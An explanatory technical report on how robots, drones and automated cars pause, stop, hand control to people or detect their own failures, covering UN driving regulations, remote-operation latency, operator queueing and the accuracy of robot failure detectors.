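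A controlled stop over 0.5 s raises the water by less than 4 mm, but the arm travels 12.5 cm before stopping. If someone's hand is 5 cm ahead, the abrupt stop is clearly better, even though it spills water. If the software is only unsure whether the table ahead is clear, and the arm has enough room, a category 2 stop does the least damage. The motors keep the glass level, and the arm can continue as soon as the software establishes that the table is clear.

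wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 stops for emergencies because they depend on the motors and their controller working properly. On the ABB arms covered by ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, emergency stop inputs trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. Universal Robots uses category 0 when an arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault. A robot therefore needs a harder stop when it may itself be faulty than when it is only unsure about its surroundings.

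### Drones that lose their link

A drone may lose the radio link to its pilot while everything on board still works. Gao and colleagues stress that a robot must still be able to respond to emergencies when it is disconnected, so the drone needs a plan stored on board. It typically waits a few seconds for the link to return, then hovers, flies home or lands, depending on its settings and condition.

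A drone that is unsure can hover, which keeps open the options of returning home or landing, but it needs to measure its position, from satellite signals or a downward camera, or the wind will carry it away. A fixed-wing drone circles instead of hovering. Returning requires the same position measurement, plus a stored home position, a flight height that clears buildings and trees, and enough battery. Landing on the spot needs the least equipment, but the drone may come down on a road, on water or in a crowd.

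The battery limits how long a drone can wait. Suppose the drone is 1.2 km from home, flies at 12 m/s and has five minutes of power left, including one minute for landing and reserve. In still air, the return takes 100 s, so it can hover for up to 140 s. Against a 5 m/s headwind, the return takes 171 s, so it can hover for only 69 s. If it waits longer, it will have to land somewhere along the way.

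A drone flying home after losing its radio link may regain the link on the way. If it then resumed its mission automatically, it would fly out of range and lose the link again. Requiring the pilot to confirm before the mission continues prevents this loop.

### Weighing a pause against continuing

All of these choices can follow one rule, which is to pause when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected harm of pausing:

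p·H > q·K

Suppose p is the probability that continuing causes a crash and H is the harm that crash would do, while q and K are the probability and harm of a crash caused by pausing. Pausing is better when its expected harm, q·K, is less than p·H, which is the case when p exceeds q·K/H.

Suppose a car's front sensors start giving conflicting readings, and continuing slowly to the next exit or car park carries a 0.5% chance of a serious crash. On a scale where a serious crash counts as 100 and a minor bump as 5, the expected harm of continuing is 0.5. The table compares three places to stop, using probabilities invented for illustration.

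| Place | Risk of stopping there | Expected harm | Stopping is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet side street | 2% chance of a minor bump | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Motorway shoulder | 0.1% chance of a serious crash while pulling over, and 0.1% while parked | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Live motorway lane | 2% chance of a serious crash | 2.0 | 2% |

With p at 0.5%, the car should stop in the side street or on the shoulder, but not in the live lane. The sensors are equally unreliable in each case, so the answer depends only on where the car would stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives examples that fit this pattern: a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt immediately.

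The length of the stop also matters. If the 2% risk in the live lane builds up evenly over a ten-minute wait, the expected harm grows by 0.2 a minute. Stopping would then be better than continuing only if the wait were shorter than two and a half minutes. A car cannot make this comparison properly without an estimate of how long it will have to wait.

SAE International describes a similar comparison between continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. A system that has misjudged a scene may also misjudge p, which would make the formula's result unreliable. The formula also treats each vehicle separately, so it underestimates the harm when many stop at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

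### Whether a stop in a live lane should count

Under SAE International's definition, a vehicle that stops in a live traffic lane can still be in a minimal risk condition, even though that may be the worst available place to stop. The notes to the definition allow anything from stopping in the vehicle's current path to driving back to the depot.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers that cars park out of traffic, but it lists cases in which stopping in the lane is the best or only option. An axle may break, a flood may block the road, or several sensors may contradict one another. Slow traffic may keep a car from reaching the roadside before its reserve power runs out. A ban on stopping in the lane could make a car with failing sensors cross traffic it can no longer detect.

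In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued for a stricter definition that would split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can actually reach, and the "expected" condition is the state a fully working automated driving system should reach with the same vehicle on the same road.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect automated driving system (ADS) may be unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both definitions. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may be unable to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but Smith would still count this as a failure of the ADS, because a working one would have reached the shoulder.

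Smith's main argument is based on the levels of automation, under which a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever state a particular automated driving system (ADS) can reach, every ADS that reliably stops meets the requirement. A system that can only stop in its lane when the fallback user ignores a takeover request would then qualify as level 4, although it is the standard example of level 3. A fixed expectation also prevents a developer from lowering the requirement by leaving out backup power. Smith concedes that the boundary between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either, but points out that SAE International already relies on it to define failure mitigation.

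The disagreement is more about how to classify the car's behavior afterwards than about what the car should do. Smith accepts that a damaged car may have to stop in its lane, but wants the stop to count as a failure when the ADS is the reason. Classification also matters for cars that are undamaged but unsure. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says a system arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance where a human driver would not pause.

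The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months. The drafters now prefer the term "mitigated risk condition", and amendments summarised by GlobalAutoRegs replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

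SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance that accompanies the regulation, would clarify that a vehicle leaving its operating conditions must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, allows a minimal risk manoeuvre to break traffic rules to reduce risk, and gives stopping in the lane as an example. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting, the UN text neither defines an unsafe stopping place nor requires manufacturers to report a stop in one. Without a reporting requirement, a stop in a live lane that causes no crash could be counted as a success and never reported to a regulator. This strengthens Smith's case for a stricter definition, or at least for requiring manufacturers to report these stops.

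## Handing control or decisions to a person

When a machine stops because it cannot interpret a scene, the fifth approach is to hand the problem to a person so that the machine can carry on. Supporters argue that people can use general experience to make sense of situations that are new to the machine, such as a road worker waving cars onto the pavement to get around a burst water main, though this argument weakens as AI improves. They also argue that some decisions, such as whether to drive around a police cordon, should belong to someone who can answer for them, and better AI does not weaken this argument.

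The person can take over the controls, or make a single decision while the machine keeps controlling its own movement. Either way, the person needs at least a few seconds to respond, so the machine has to stay safe by itself until then.

### A level 3 handover step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways and similar roads at speeds up to 130 km/h. It sets requirements for each stage of a handover.

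The car first has to detect that it is reaching its limits. When it knows about an event in advance, such as the motorway exit on the planned route, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car that waits 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels 361 m before braking and 163 m while braking, so it has to make the request at least 524 m ahead. For unplanned events, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, however little time is left.

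The request to take over combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Films and other entertainment on the car's built-in screens stop when the request begins. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it is not normally allowed to stop at this stage. Within 4 s, the alert must escalate and include something the person can feel, such as a vibrating seat.

Long before it makes a takeover request, the car starts checking whether the person is in the driving seat, belted and available. It must detect at least two separate signs of availability from the past 30 s, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 s, it must make a takeover request. Unbuckling the belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a request.

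When the car asks a person to take over, taking hold of the steering wheel transfers control only if the car confirms that they are paying attention, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. The person can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The emergency braking system then stays on, but the car is not allowed to switch automatically to a driver-assistance function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which removes one source of confusion about who is driving.

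If nobody responds to the request to take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights. Once it has stopped, it cannot move off without manual input, and the automation stays unavailable until someone restarts the engine.

Together, these stages can take over a minute. If the person falls asleep while the car is travelling at 130 km/h, just after it has registered signs that they are available, the car may take 30 s to notice that those signs have stopped, 15 s to warn the person, 10 s to wait for a response and 9 s to brake. It travels about 2.1 km in that time, and the automation has to handle everything it meets on the way.

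### What the 4 and 10 seconds govern

Regulation 157 contains figures of 4 s and 10 s that govern different things, but summaries variously give one or the other as the handover time.

| Time after the request | What it governs |
|---|---|
| 4 s | The latest moment at which the alert must escalate |
| 10 s | The earliest moment at which the automatic stop may begin if nobody responds |
| 0 s | The earliest moment for the automatic stop after a severe failure of the car or the automation |

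The 4 s and 10 s periods are not deadlines for the person, and they do not guarantee a particular time budget, which is the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. For example, a car travelling at a constant 130 km/h that detects roadworks 300 m ahead would reach them in about 8 s, before the automatic stop had begun.

Regulation 157 therefore requires the car, not the person, to handle emergencies. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. When only braking at 5 m/s² or harder could prevent a collision, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, and it may keep control until the danger has passed. The takeover request is meant for problems that leave the person time to respond. Driving-simulator studies have measured how much time people need.

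### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and, as GlobalAutoRegs lists it, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

The UN regulation and the GTR share a technical basis but differ in legal effect. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), countries that apply UN regulations, including Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, are bound by them and recognise one another's approvals. The GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says each signatory is expected to start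 bringing some or all of the GTR into national law, and to give written notice if it decides it cannot. The June vote did not bring Regulation 185 into force, because the UN objection period runs until late January 2027.

Both texts divide automated driving features into two types. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that an ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user and an ADSF-2 feature does not. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If the user is absent or does not respond, the vehicle must enter a mitigated risk condition by itself.

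Whether a vehicle has a fallback user also matters when a police officer gives an instruction that the automation cannot follow. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an ADSF-1 vehicle could transfer control to the fallback user. For an ADSF-2 vehicle, which has no fallback user, an earlier version that GlobalAutoRegs summarises suggests remote intervention or letting the officer drive.

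The draft GTR's readiness check is less specific than the one in Regulation 157. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes the draft as requiring continuous assessment of whether the user is "awake" and "correctly seated". The group supports the principle but says the draft does not define either term clearly enough. It also warns that changing light and eyewear can interfere with monitoring systems. A more basic problem is that a user can meet both conditions while absorbed in a film on their phone.

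Another clause requires the user's gaze to be directed to "the driving task relevant area", which proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divides into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Having looked at just one of these zones could be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. The gaze criteria in Regulation 157 list only the road ahead and the mirrors, although manufacturers may propose other criteria that are equally safe.

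The GTR also sets no equivalent of the 4 s and 10 s limits. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the GTR contains general duties, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance requirements. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe).

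Each manufacturer therefore has to justify its own handover times. One advantage over a fixed limit is that the right time depends on the speed, the road and what the person has been doing. But safety then depends on how good the manufacturer's evidence is and how closely an authority examines it. Guidance proposed by the European Commission and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers test a representative range of users, not only engineers. It encourages them to explain their choice of how many participants to test but sets no minimum.

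Handing over control also raises the question of who is to blame for a crash. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automation is driving. This matters most in the seconds after a takeover request, because if the request alone made the person responsible, a manufacturer could shift the blame for a crash by sounding an alert just before it. Regulation 157 addresses the technical side of this problem by requiring the system to keep driving until the person takes control or the car stops.

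### Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to take over, so any human help has to come over a network. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice but does not steer it, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes in real time.

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a delivery van and cannot tell whether the van is parked. A remote assistant studies the video for 8 s and advises the car to go around. If a cyclist has moved into the gap by then, the car's own sensors should detect the cyclist, and the car can wait. Network delay makes the wait behind the van longer but does not add to the car's stopping distance.

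A self-driving car can catch a remote assistant's mistake only when it can check the answer itself. If the car needs help because its cameras cannot determine whether a traffic light is green, it cannot detect a wrong answer. Remote assistance is therefore safest when the person makes a judgement and the car can still detect any immediate danger.

The first versions of Regulation 185 and the GTR do not cover remote assistance. The drafting group has listed it as a topic for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

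In remote driving, every delay adds to the response time. The video has to reach the operator, the operator has to respond, and the command has to travel back:

t = t_camera + t_uplink + t_display + t_operator + t_downlink + t_vehicle

The table uses illustrative values for a car driving at 36 km/h, or 10 m/s.

| Step | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera records and compresses the image | 80 ms | 0.8 m |
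| Network carries the video to the operator | 50 ms | 0.5 m |
| Computer decodes and displays it | 50 ms | 0.5 m |
| Operator notices the hazard and brakes | 1,000 ms | 10.0 m |
| Network carries the command back | 50 ms | 0.5 m |
| Vehicle applies the brakes | 100 ms | 1.0 m |
| Total | 1,330 ms | 13.3 m |

Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 7.1 m, so the car needs about 20.4 m to stop. A driver in the car with the same reaction time would need 18.1 m. Two-way network delay accounts for only 1 m of the difference, and handling the video for the other 1.3 m. A faster network alone would therefore help less than its advertised latency might suggest.

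Irregular delays are more dangerous than constant ones. If the video freezes for half a second as a hazard appears, a car moving at 35 km/h travels about 5 m further before the operator can react. To stop within 20 m of clear road, the car then has to be driving at no more than about 30 km/h, rather than 35 km/h. The operator cannot predict these freezes, so the car has to either stay at the lower speed or slow down automatically whenever the connection becomes unreliable.

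The calculation also assumes that the operator is already watching. Someone who first has to answer a call and work out what is happening might need another 10 s, during which the car would travel 100 m. A remote operator can move a stopped car, or guide one slowly under constant attention, but cannot respond in time when a moving car meets a sudden hazard that the automation has missed. The car also needs to be able to stop on its own if the connection fails.

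### Robots that ask for help

A robot arm can often hold still while it waits for a person, so asking for help works better for it than for a car in traffic. Deciding when to ask is difficult, because constant requests take up all of the person's time, while too few lead to failures the person might have prevented.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) is an early method for deciding when a robot should get help from a person. The robot learns its task by imitating human demonstrations, and it requests help when either of two measures exceeds a threshold.

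- The novelty test compares several networks trained on different samples of the demonstrations. If they propose very different movements, the robot has probably not seen a situation like this one.
- The risk test uses another network to estimate the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current position. A robot may be in a familiar situation and still be likely to fail, for instance when it has to thread a cable through a narrow gap.

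The person chooses how much of the time they are willing to help, and the method sets the thresholds to match, based on the situations the robot has met so far. The robot takes control back when its proposed movements agree closely with the person's and the estimated risk is low. It also learns from the person's corrections. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better, and the people 58% better, than with the next-best method.

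Limiting how often a robot can ask for help based on a person's available time does not ensure safety. If the person agrees to help in 10% of situations but 15% are dangerous, the robot will handle some of the dangerous ones alone.

In *ARMADA* (2025), several physical robots work in parallel, each with a failure detector that monitors its AI controller and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. A person then takes over that robot while the others continue, and the system uses the corrections for further training. The paper reports a more than fourfold increase in success rate and less than half the rate of human intervention over several rounds on four tasks, compared with earlier methods that involved a person. The benefit depends on the detector, because nobody is watching a robot that fails without raising an alarm.

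ARMADA is an example of shared control, a term that covers several ways of dividing the work. In the simplest, the person and the AI take turns. They can also act at the same time, with the robot blending their commands:

u = (1 − w)·u_AI + w·u_person

Here u is the command sent to the motors and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the person. Blending can smooth out small errors, but it fails when the person and the AI have good plans that conflict. If the AI steers the gripper 10 cm to the left of a mug and the person steers it 10 cm to the right, equal weights send the gripper straight into the mug.

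Dividing the task by type of decision avoids relying on a person to react in time. The person might choose which object to pick up and from which side, while a fast controller on the robot regulates the grip. A remote operator who sees an egg crack on a video feed is too late to prevent it, but a local force limit can act before the shell breaks.

### One operator for many machines

If machines ask for help only occasionally, one operator can serve a whole fleet. A hundred delivery robots that each ask once every five hours make 20 requests an hour. If each request takes 2 minutes to handle, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time.

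The waiting time is longer than this suggests because requests come at irregular intervals. In the standard model of a queue with one operator, requests arrive at random and vary in length around their average. The average wait before the operator responds is

W = ρ·s/(1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time per request and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. In the table, s is assumed to be 2 minutes.

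| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 min | 6% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 min | 29% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 min | 55% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 min | 70% |

An increase from 20 to 25 requests an hour adds a quarter to the work but makes the average wait two and a half times as long. A company that wants short waits has to pay operators who are idle much of the time.

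Larger teams are more efficient. When two operators share one queue of 40 requests an hour, the average wait is 1.6 minutes, compared with 4 minutes if each serves half of the fleet. But these averages apply only if the machines run into trouble independently. If a storm makes 100 machines ask for help at once, ten operators who spend 2 minutes on each request take 18 minutes to reach the last machines.

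A car that has paused in a traffic lane stays there longer when the queue for an operator is longer. Operators can answer urgent requests first, but only if the machines can tell which requests are urgent. More cautious machines ask for help more often, which lengthens the queue for all of them. If every machine in the example asked twice as often, raising the total from 10 to 20 requests an hour, the average wait would quadruple, including for the machine that most needed help.

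## Whether a system can tell in time that it is failing

Pausing and asking for help both depend on the machine noticing trouble early enough. An alarm leaves enough time only if

L > t_r + t_s

Here L is the time from the alarm to the harm if nothing changes, t_r is the time needed to start responding, and t_s is the time the response takes to make the machine safe.

Suppose a robot arm is about to knock a glass off a shelf. If its controller takes 0.2 s to react to an alarm and another 0.5 s to bring the arm to a controlled stop, the alarm must come at least 0.7 s before contact. If the plan is instead to call a person who needs 10 s to understand the scene, an alarm 2 s before contact is too late unless the arm first stops by itself.

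Robot arms are a convenient place to study failure detectors, because researchers can let them fail thousands of times in simulation.

### Signs of trouble

One warning sign of failure is a scene unlike anything in past successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, FIPER, that measures this novelty with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. Their outputs nearly match on familiar observations and differ more on unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the difference as a novelty score.

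Novelty alone is a poor sign of failure, since a robot trained only on blue mugs may handle a red one well. Many detectors therefore check the planned movements, which the model produces in chunks that usually overlap in time. If the old chunk moves the gripper left while the new one moves it right, something may be wrong. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents Sentinel, which detects erratic behaviour using a score for this consistency, called STAC. But a model also changes its plan when it settles on one of several good routes. In the robot-arm experiment by Liu and Thapa Magar, disagreement between chunks did not identify the episodes that delay harmed most.

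A detector can also have the model compute several chunks from the same image and compare them. Variance is misleading here because it is high when half the chunks pass a mug on the left and half on the right, even though every plan is sound. FIPER instead sorts the sampled movements into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low when they form a few tight clusters. Eight samples split evenly between two bins have an entropy of 1 bit, while eight samples in eight different bins have 3 bits.

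*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the spread without drawing many samples, by calculating how much a movement would change if the model's weights took other values that also fit its training data. An earlier method, BayesDiff, underestimates the spread because it treats the error in the weights as if it were new at each of the small steps in which the model refines a movement. If a slightly wrong weight shifts the result by 0.01 in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the total shift is 1, but treating the shifts as independent would typically give a total of only 0.1. In a small test with 100 steps, BayesDiff reported 1/46 of the correct variance, while the new method came within 1%. BayesDiff's underestimate shrinks with fewer steps, so it would be milder in the many VLA models that use about ten. On three robot benchmarks, the new method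 was better calibrated than BayesDiff and matched or beat several other uncertainty estimates. A more accurate estimate makes it easier to set a sensible alarm threshold, but the alarm will not necessarily come earlier.

Other detectors monitor the model's internal activations. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), unrelated to the sound-based gripping system of the same name, trains a small network called a probe on runs labelled as successes or failures. At every step, the probe turns the VLA model's activations into a risk score. The aim was a single detector for many tasks, so that a general-purpose robot would not need a new one for each. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) found that such internal features can predict failure before the robot reaches an estimated point of no return.

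Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested how well a probe and an action disagreement score each picked out the steps leading up to a failure. They blocked part of the camera's view, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%, and measured each detector by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.972 and action disagreement reached 0.496.

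Motor commands can also help predict failure, though some signals work only for some types of model. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, ran three types of robot model through 450 episodes. The rate at which commands reversed direction predicted failure in all three, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.93. The AUROC for jerky motion ranged from 0.41 to 0.88, depending on the type of model.

None of these signals is well suited to detecting when a robot is moving smoothly and confidently towards the wrong goal. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated that 43% of the failures they examined in the VLA model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 involved choosing the wrong target or losing track of the task. In one example, the robot was told to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, but it started stirring after adding only one. A second model that compares the camera images with the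 instruction can catch this kind of mistake, and Sentinel includes one. Shen and colleagues built a supervision system, RoboHarness-Zero, around the same idea.

RoboHarness-Zero is slow. It normally checks progress after every 8 s of motion, and waiting for the supervising model took up 87% of the running time in simulation. A physical scene would keep changing during those waits, so this kind of monitor is much better suited to detecting a stalled task than a falling glass.

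### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these signals needs a limit above which the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction derives that limit from past runs. A simple version has four steps.

1. Collect M successful runs under the conditions the robot will face.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate δ.
4. Sort the noted scores from low to high and use the k-th as the threshold, where k is (M + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up.

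With 50 runs and a δ of 10%, k is 46. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. This probability doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. A similar guarantee for catching failures would require examples of failures. Römer and colleagues chose not to use any, because failures can be dangerous to produce and nobody can collect every kind.

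Low false-alarm rates also require a lot of data. By the rule above, a δ of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs, and with only ten, δ cannot be lower than about 9%. Römer and colleagues had 50 runs for each simulated task but ten for each of their two physical tasks.

When conditions change, a new run can no longer be validly ranked against the old ones, as the calculation requires. FIPER's tests deliberately included blocks of new sizes and ropes in new positions. FIPER gave false alarms on 13% and 16% of successful runs with the two kinds of threshold that the guarantee covers, although these were set for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. Some of the excess may instead come from using the same runs for training and calibration, since the guarantee strictly requires separate ones.

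A failure detector can perform much worse on new data than on the data used to set it up. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a SAFE-style detector and set its threshold to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs. On new data, the false alarm rate averaged 26.5%. Mahato and Ren trained a probe with a partly blocked camera, and its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when the camera shook instead.

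One remedy is to include changed conditions in the data from the start. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, both to train a SAFE probe and to set its threshold. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Robot model and setting | Flag every run as a failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
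|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting. But on the physical arm running π0, flagging every run as a failure would have earned a higher F1 score than either detector. That strategy gets a high F1 when most runs fail, as they did here, so the result doesn't mean the detectors are useless. Still, SAFECAST's improved score is little evidence that it is good enough to rely on. The scores also apply to whole runs, so a late alarm can count as much as an early one.

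### Both signals or either one

FIPER combines its novelty score with the entropy of the planned movements, summing each over recent steps so that a single odd image does not set off the alarm. Römer and colleagues tested two rules, one that raises the alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds and one that raises it when either does. They used five tasks, including sorting blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Detection time in the table is when the alarm went off, as a share of the longest allowed run, averaged over the failures that the detector caught.

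| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both | Guaranteed band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both | Guaranteed constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either | Guaranteed constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either | Separate limit for each moment | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

FIPER's headline result, a balanced accuracy of 78%, comes from the first row. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. That row uses the only kind of threshold the conformal guarantee does not cover. It sets a separate limit for each moment, so a successful run has many chances to exceed one.

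Requiring both signals makes sense when interrupting a run is very disruptive. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either one when a failure could endanger people or damage costly items. With the constant threshold, this moves the alarm from 0.45 to 0.20 of the longest run's length, which is 15 s earlier if that run lasts a minute, but it also interrupts more than half of the successful runs. That would be tolerable if the arm only slows down for a second, but not if it calls a person each time. Accepting either signal also weakens the guarantee, because two scores that each keep the false alarm rate within δ can together produce a rate of up to 2δ.

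Römer and colleagues also tested STAC alone, without the second model used in Sentinel. It averaged a balanced accuracy of 68% and a detection time of 0.42. It did well on the chair-pushing task (88%, against 96% for FIPER) but no better than guessing on the block-sorting task (48%), which has several valid ways to proceed.

These detection times are measured from the start of a run, but whether an alarm is useful depends on how much time is left before harm. An alarm at 0.30 is early if the robot drops an object at 0.80, but useless if it drops the object at 0.25.

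Accuracy figures can also hide late alarms because failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a score that keeps growing will eventually separate the two. In RESCUE, every failed run ended at the time limit, and a score that only counted elapsed steps reached an AUROC of 1. One simple detector's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when only the early part of each run counted.

### When failures are rare

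Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs. A detector that catches 9 of the failures but also flags 10% of the 990 good runs produces 99 false alarms, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are real. A remote operator who spends two minutes on each alarm would spend 3.3 hours on false alarms and 18 minutes on real ones.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

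where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate on good runs. The next table applies measured rates to the same 1,000 runs. Two of its rows use *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), which tested a detector for π0.5 at two thresholds.

| Detector | Failures caught out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
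|---|---|---|---|
| *Backtrack*, strict threshold | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| *Backtrack*, looser threshold | 9.6 | 60 | 14% |
| FIPER, both signals, separate limits | 9.1 | 347 | 3% |

FIPER was tested under more varied conditions, so the table is not a ranking of the two. Even in the best row, there are more than two false alarms for every real one, and catching the last few failures triples the false alarms. As robots improve and fail less often, a larger share of alarms are false. If the robot in the first example failed only once in 1,000 runs, about one alarm in 112 would be real.

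Detectors can score even worse when alarms are counted per step instead of per run. Mahato and Ren's probe had an AUROC of 0.972, but its average precision within failed runs was only about 0.35. Averaged across thresholds, roughly a third of the steps it flagged led up to the failure.

### What happens after the alarm

An accurate alarm helps only if the robot can still do something useful. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot arm every 8 or 10 steps and restarting from each saved point several times. In some restarts, the VLA model carried on. In others, the arm first froze, put down whatever it was holding, and backed away before the model resumed. They called a point recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50%.

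In 66 failures of the model OpenVLA-OFT, carrying on from at least one saved point worked in 14 cases, and the scripted recovery did in 33. Neither response worked from any saved point in 32 cases. Where recovery was possible, the last chance came at a median of step 44 out of 220 for carrying on and step 64 for the scripted recovery. A detector that checked whether the gripper had stopped moving raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

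Much of the problem is how soon it becomes too late to act, rather than the detector itself. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. In the runs where the arm later dropped an object, the last point at which it could still have succeeded by carrying on came a median of 34 steps before the drop, when a person watching might not yet have seen anything wrong.

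The scripted recovery had limits. In one test with a deliberately weakened version of the same model, it reduced the number of failures that had a recoverable point from 50 of 51 to 43.

Needless alarms have a cost as well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it stops and starts over each time. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) · (saving per failure)/(cost per false alarm)

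Losses here are measured in resets, and a typical successful run is counted as a tenth of a reset. Stopping a doomed run at once saves about 0.23 of a reset, while stopping a run that would have succeeded loses about 1.2. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of its runs, or 0.159 failures per success. A detector that catches every failure immediately would therefore break even if it needlessly stopped 0.159 × 0.23/1.2, or about 3%, of the runs that would have succeeded. Across the two main tests, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. At a failure rate of 1%, it would be about 0.2%.

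Real detectors have less room for false alarms because they catch failures late. The detector that watched for a stationary gripper needed to keep false alarms to 1% of good runs to be useful, but it raised them on 7%. A rule that ignored the sensors and stopped every unfinished run at step 168 wasted less. In the two main tests, none of the real detectors clearly did better than never intervening. They were more useful when failures were common. With the weakened model, the SAFE-style detector gave a net benefit in three of six evaluations, and its largest gain came where 34% of runs failed.

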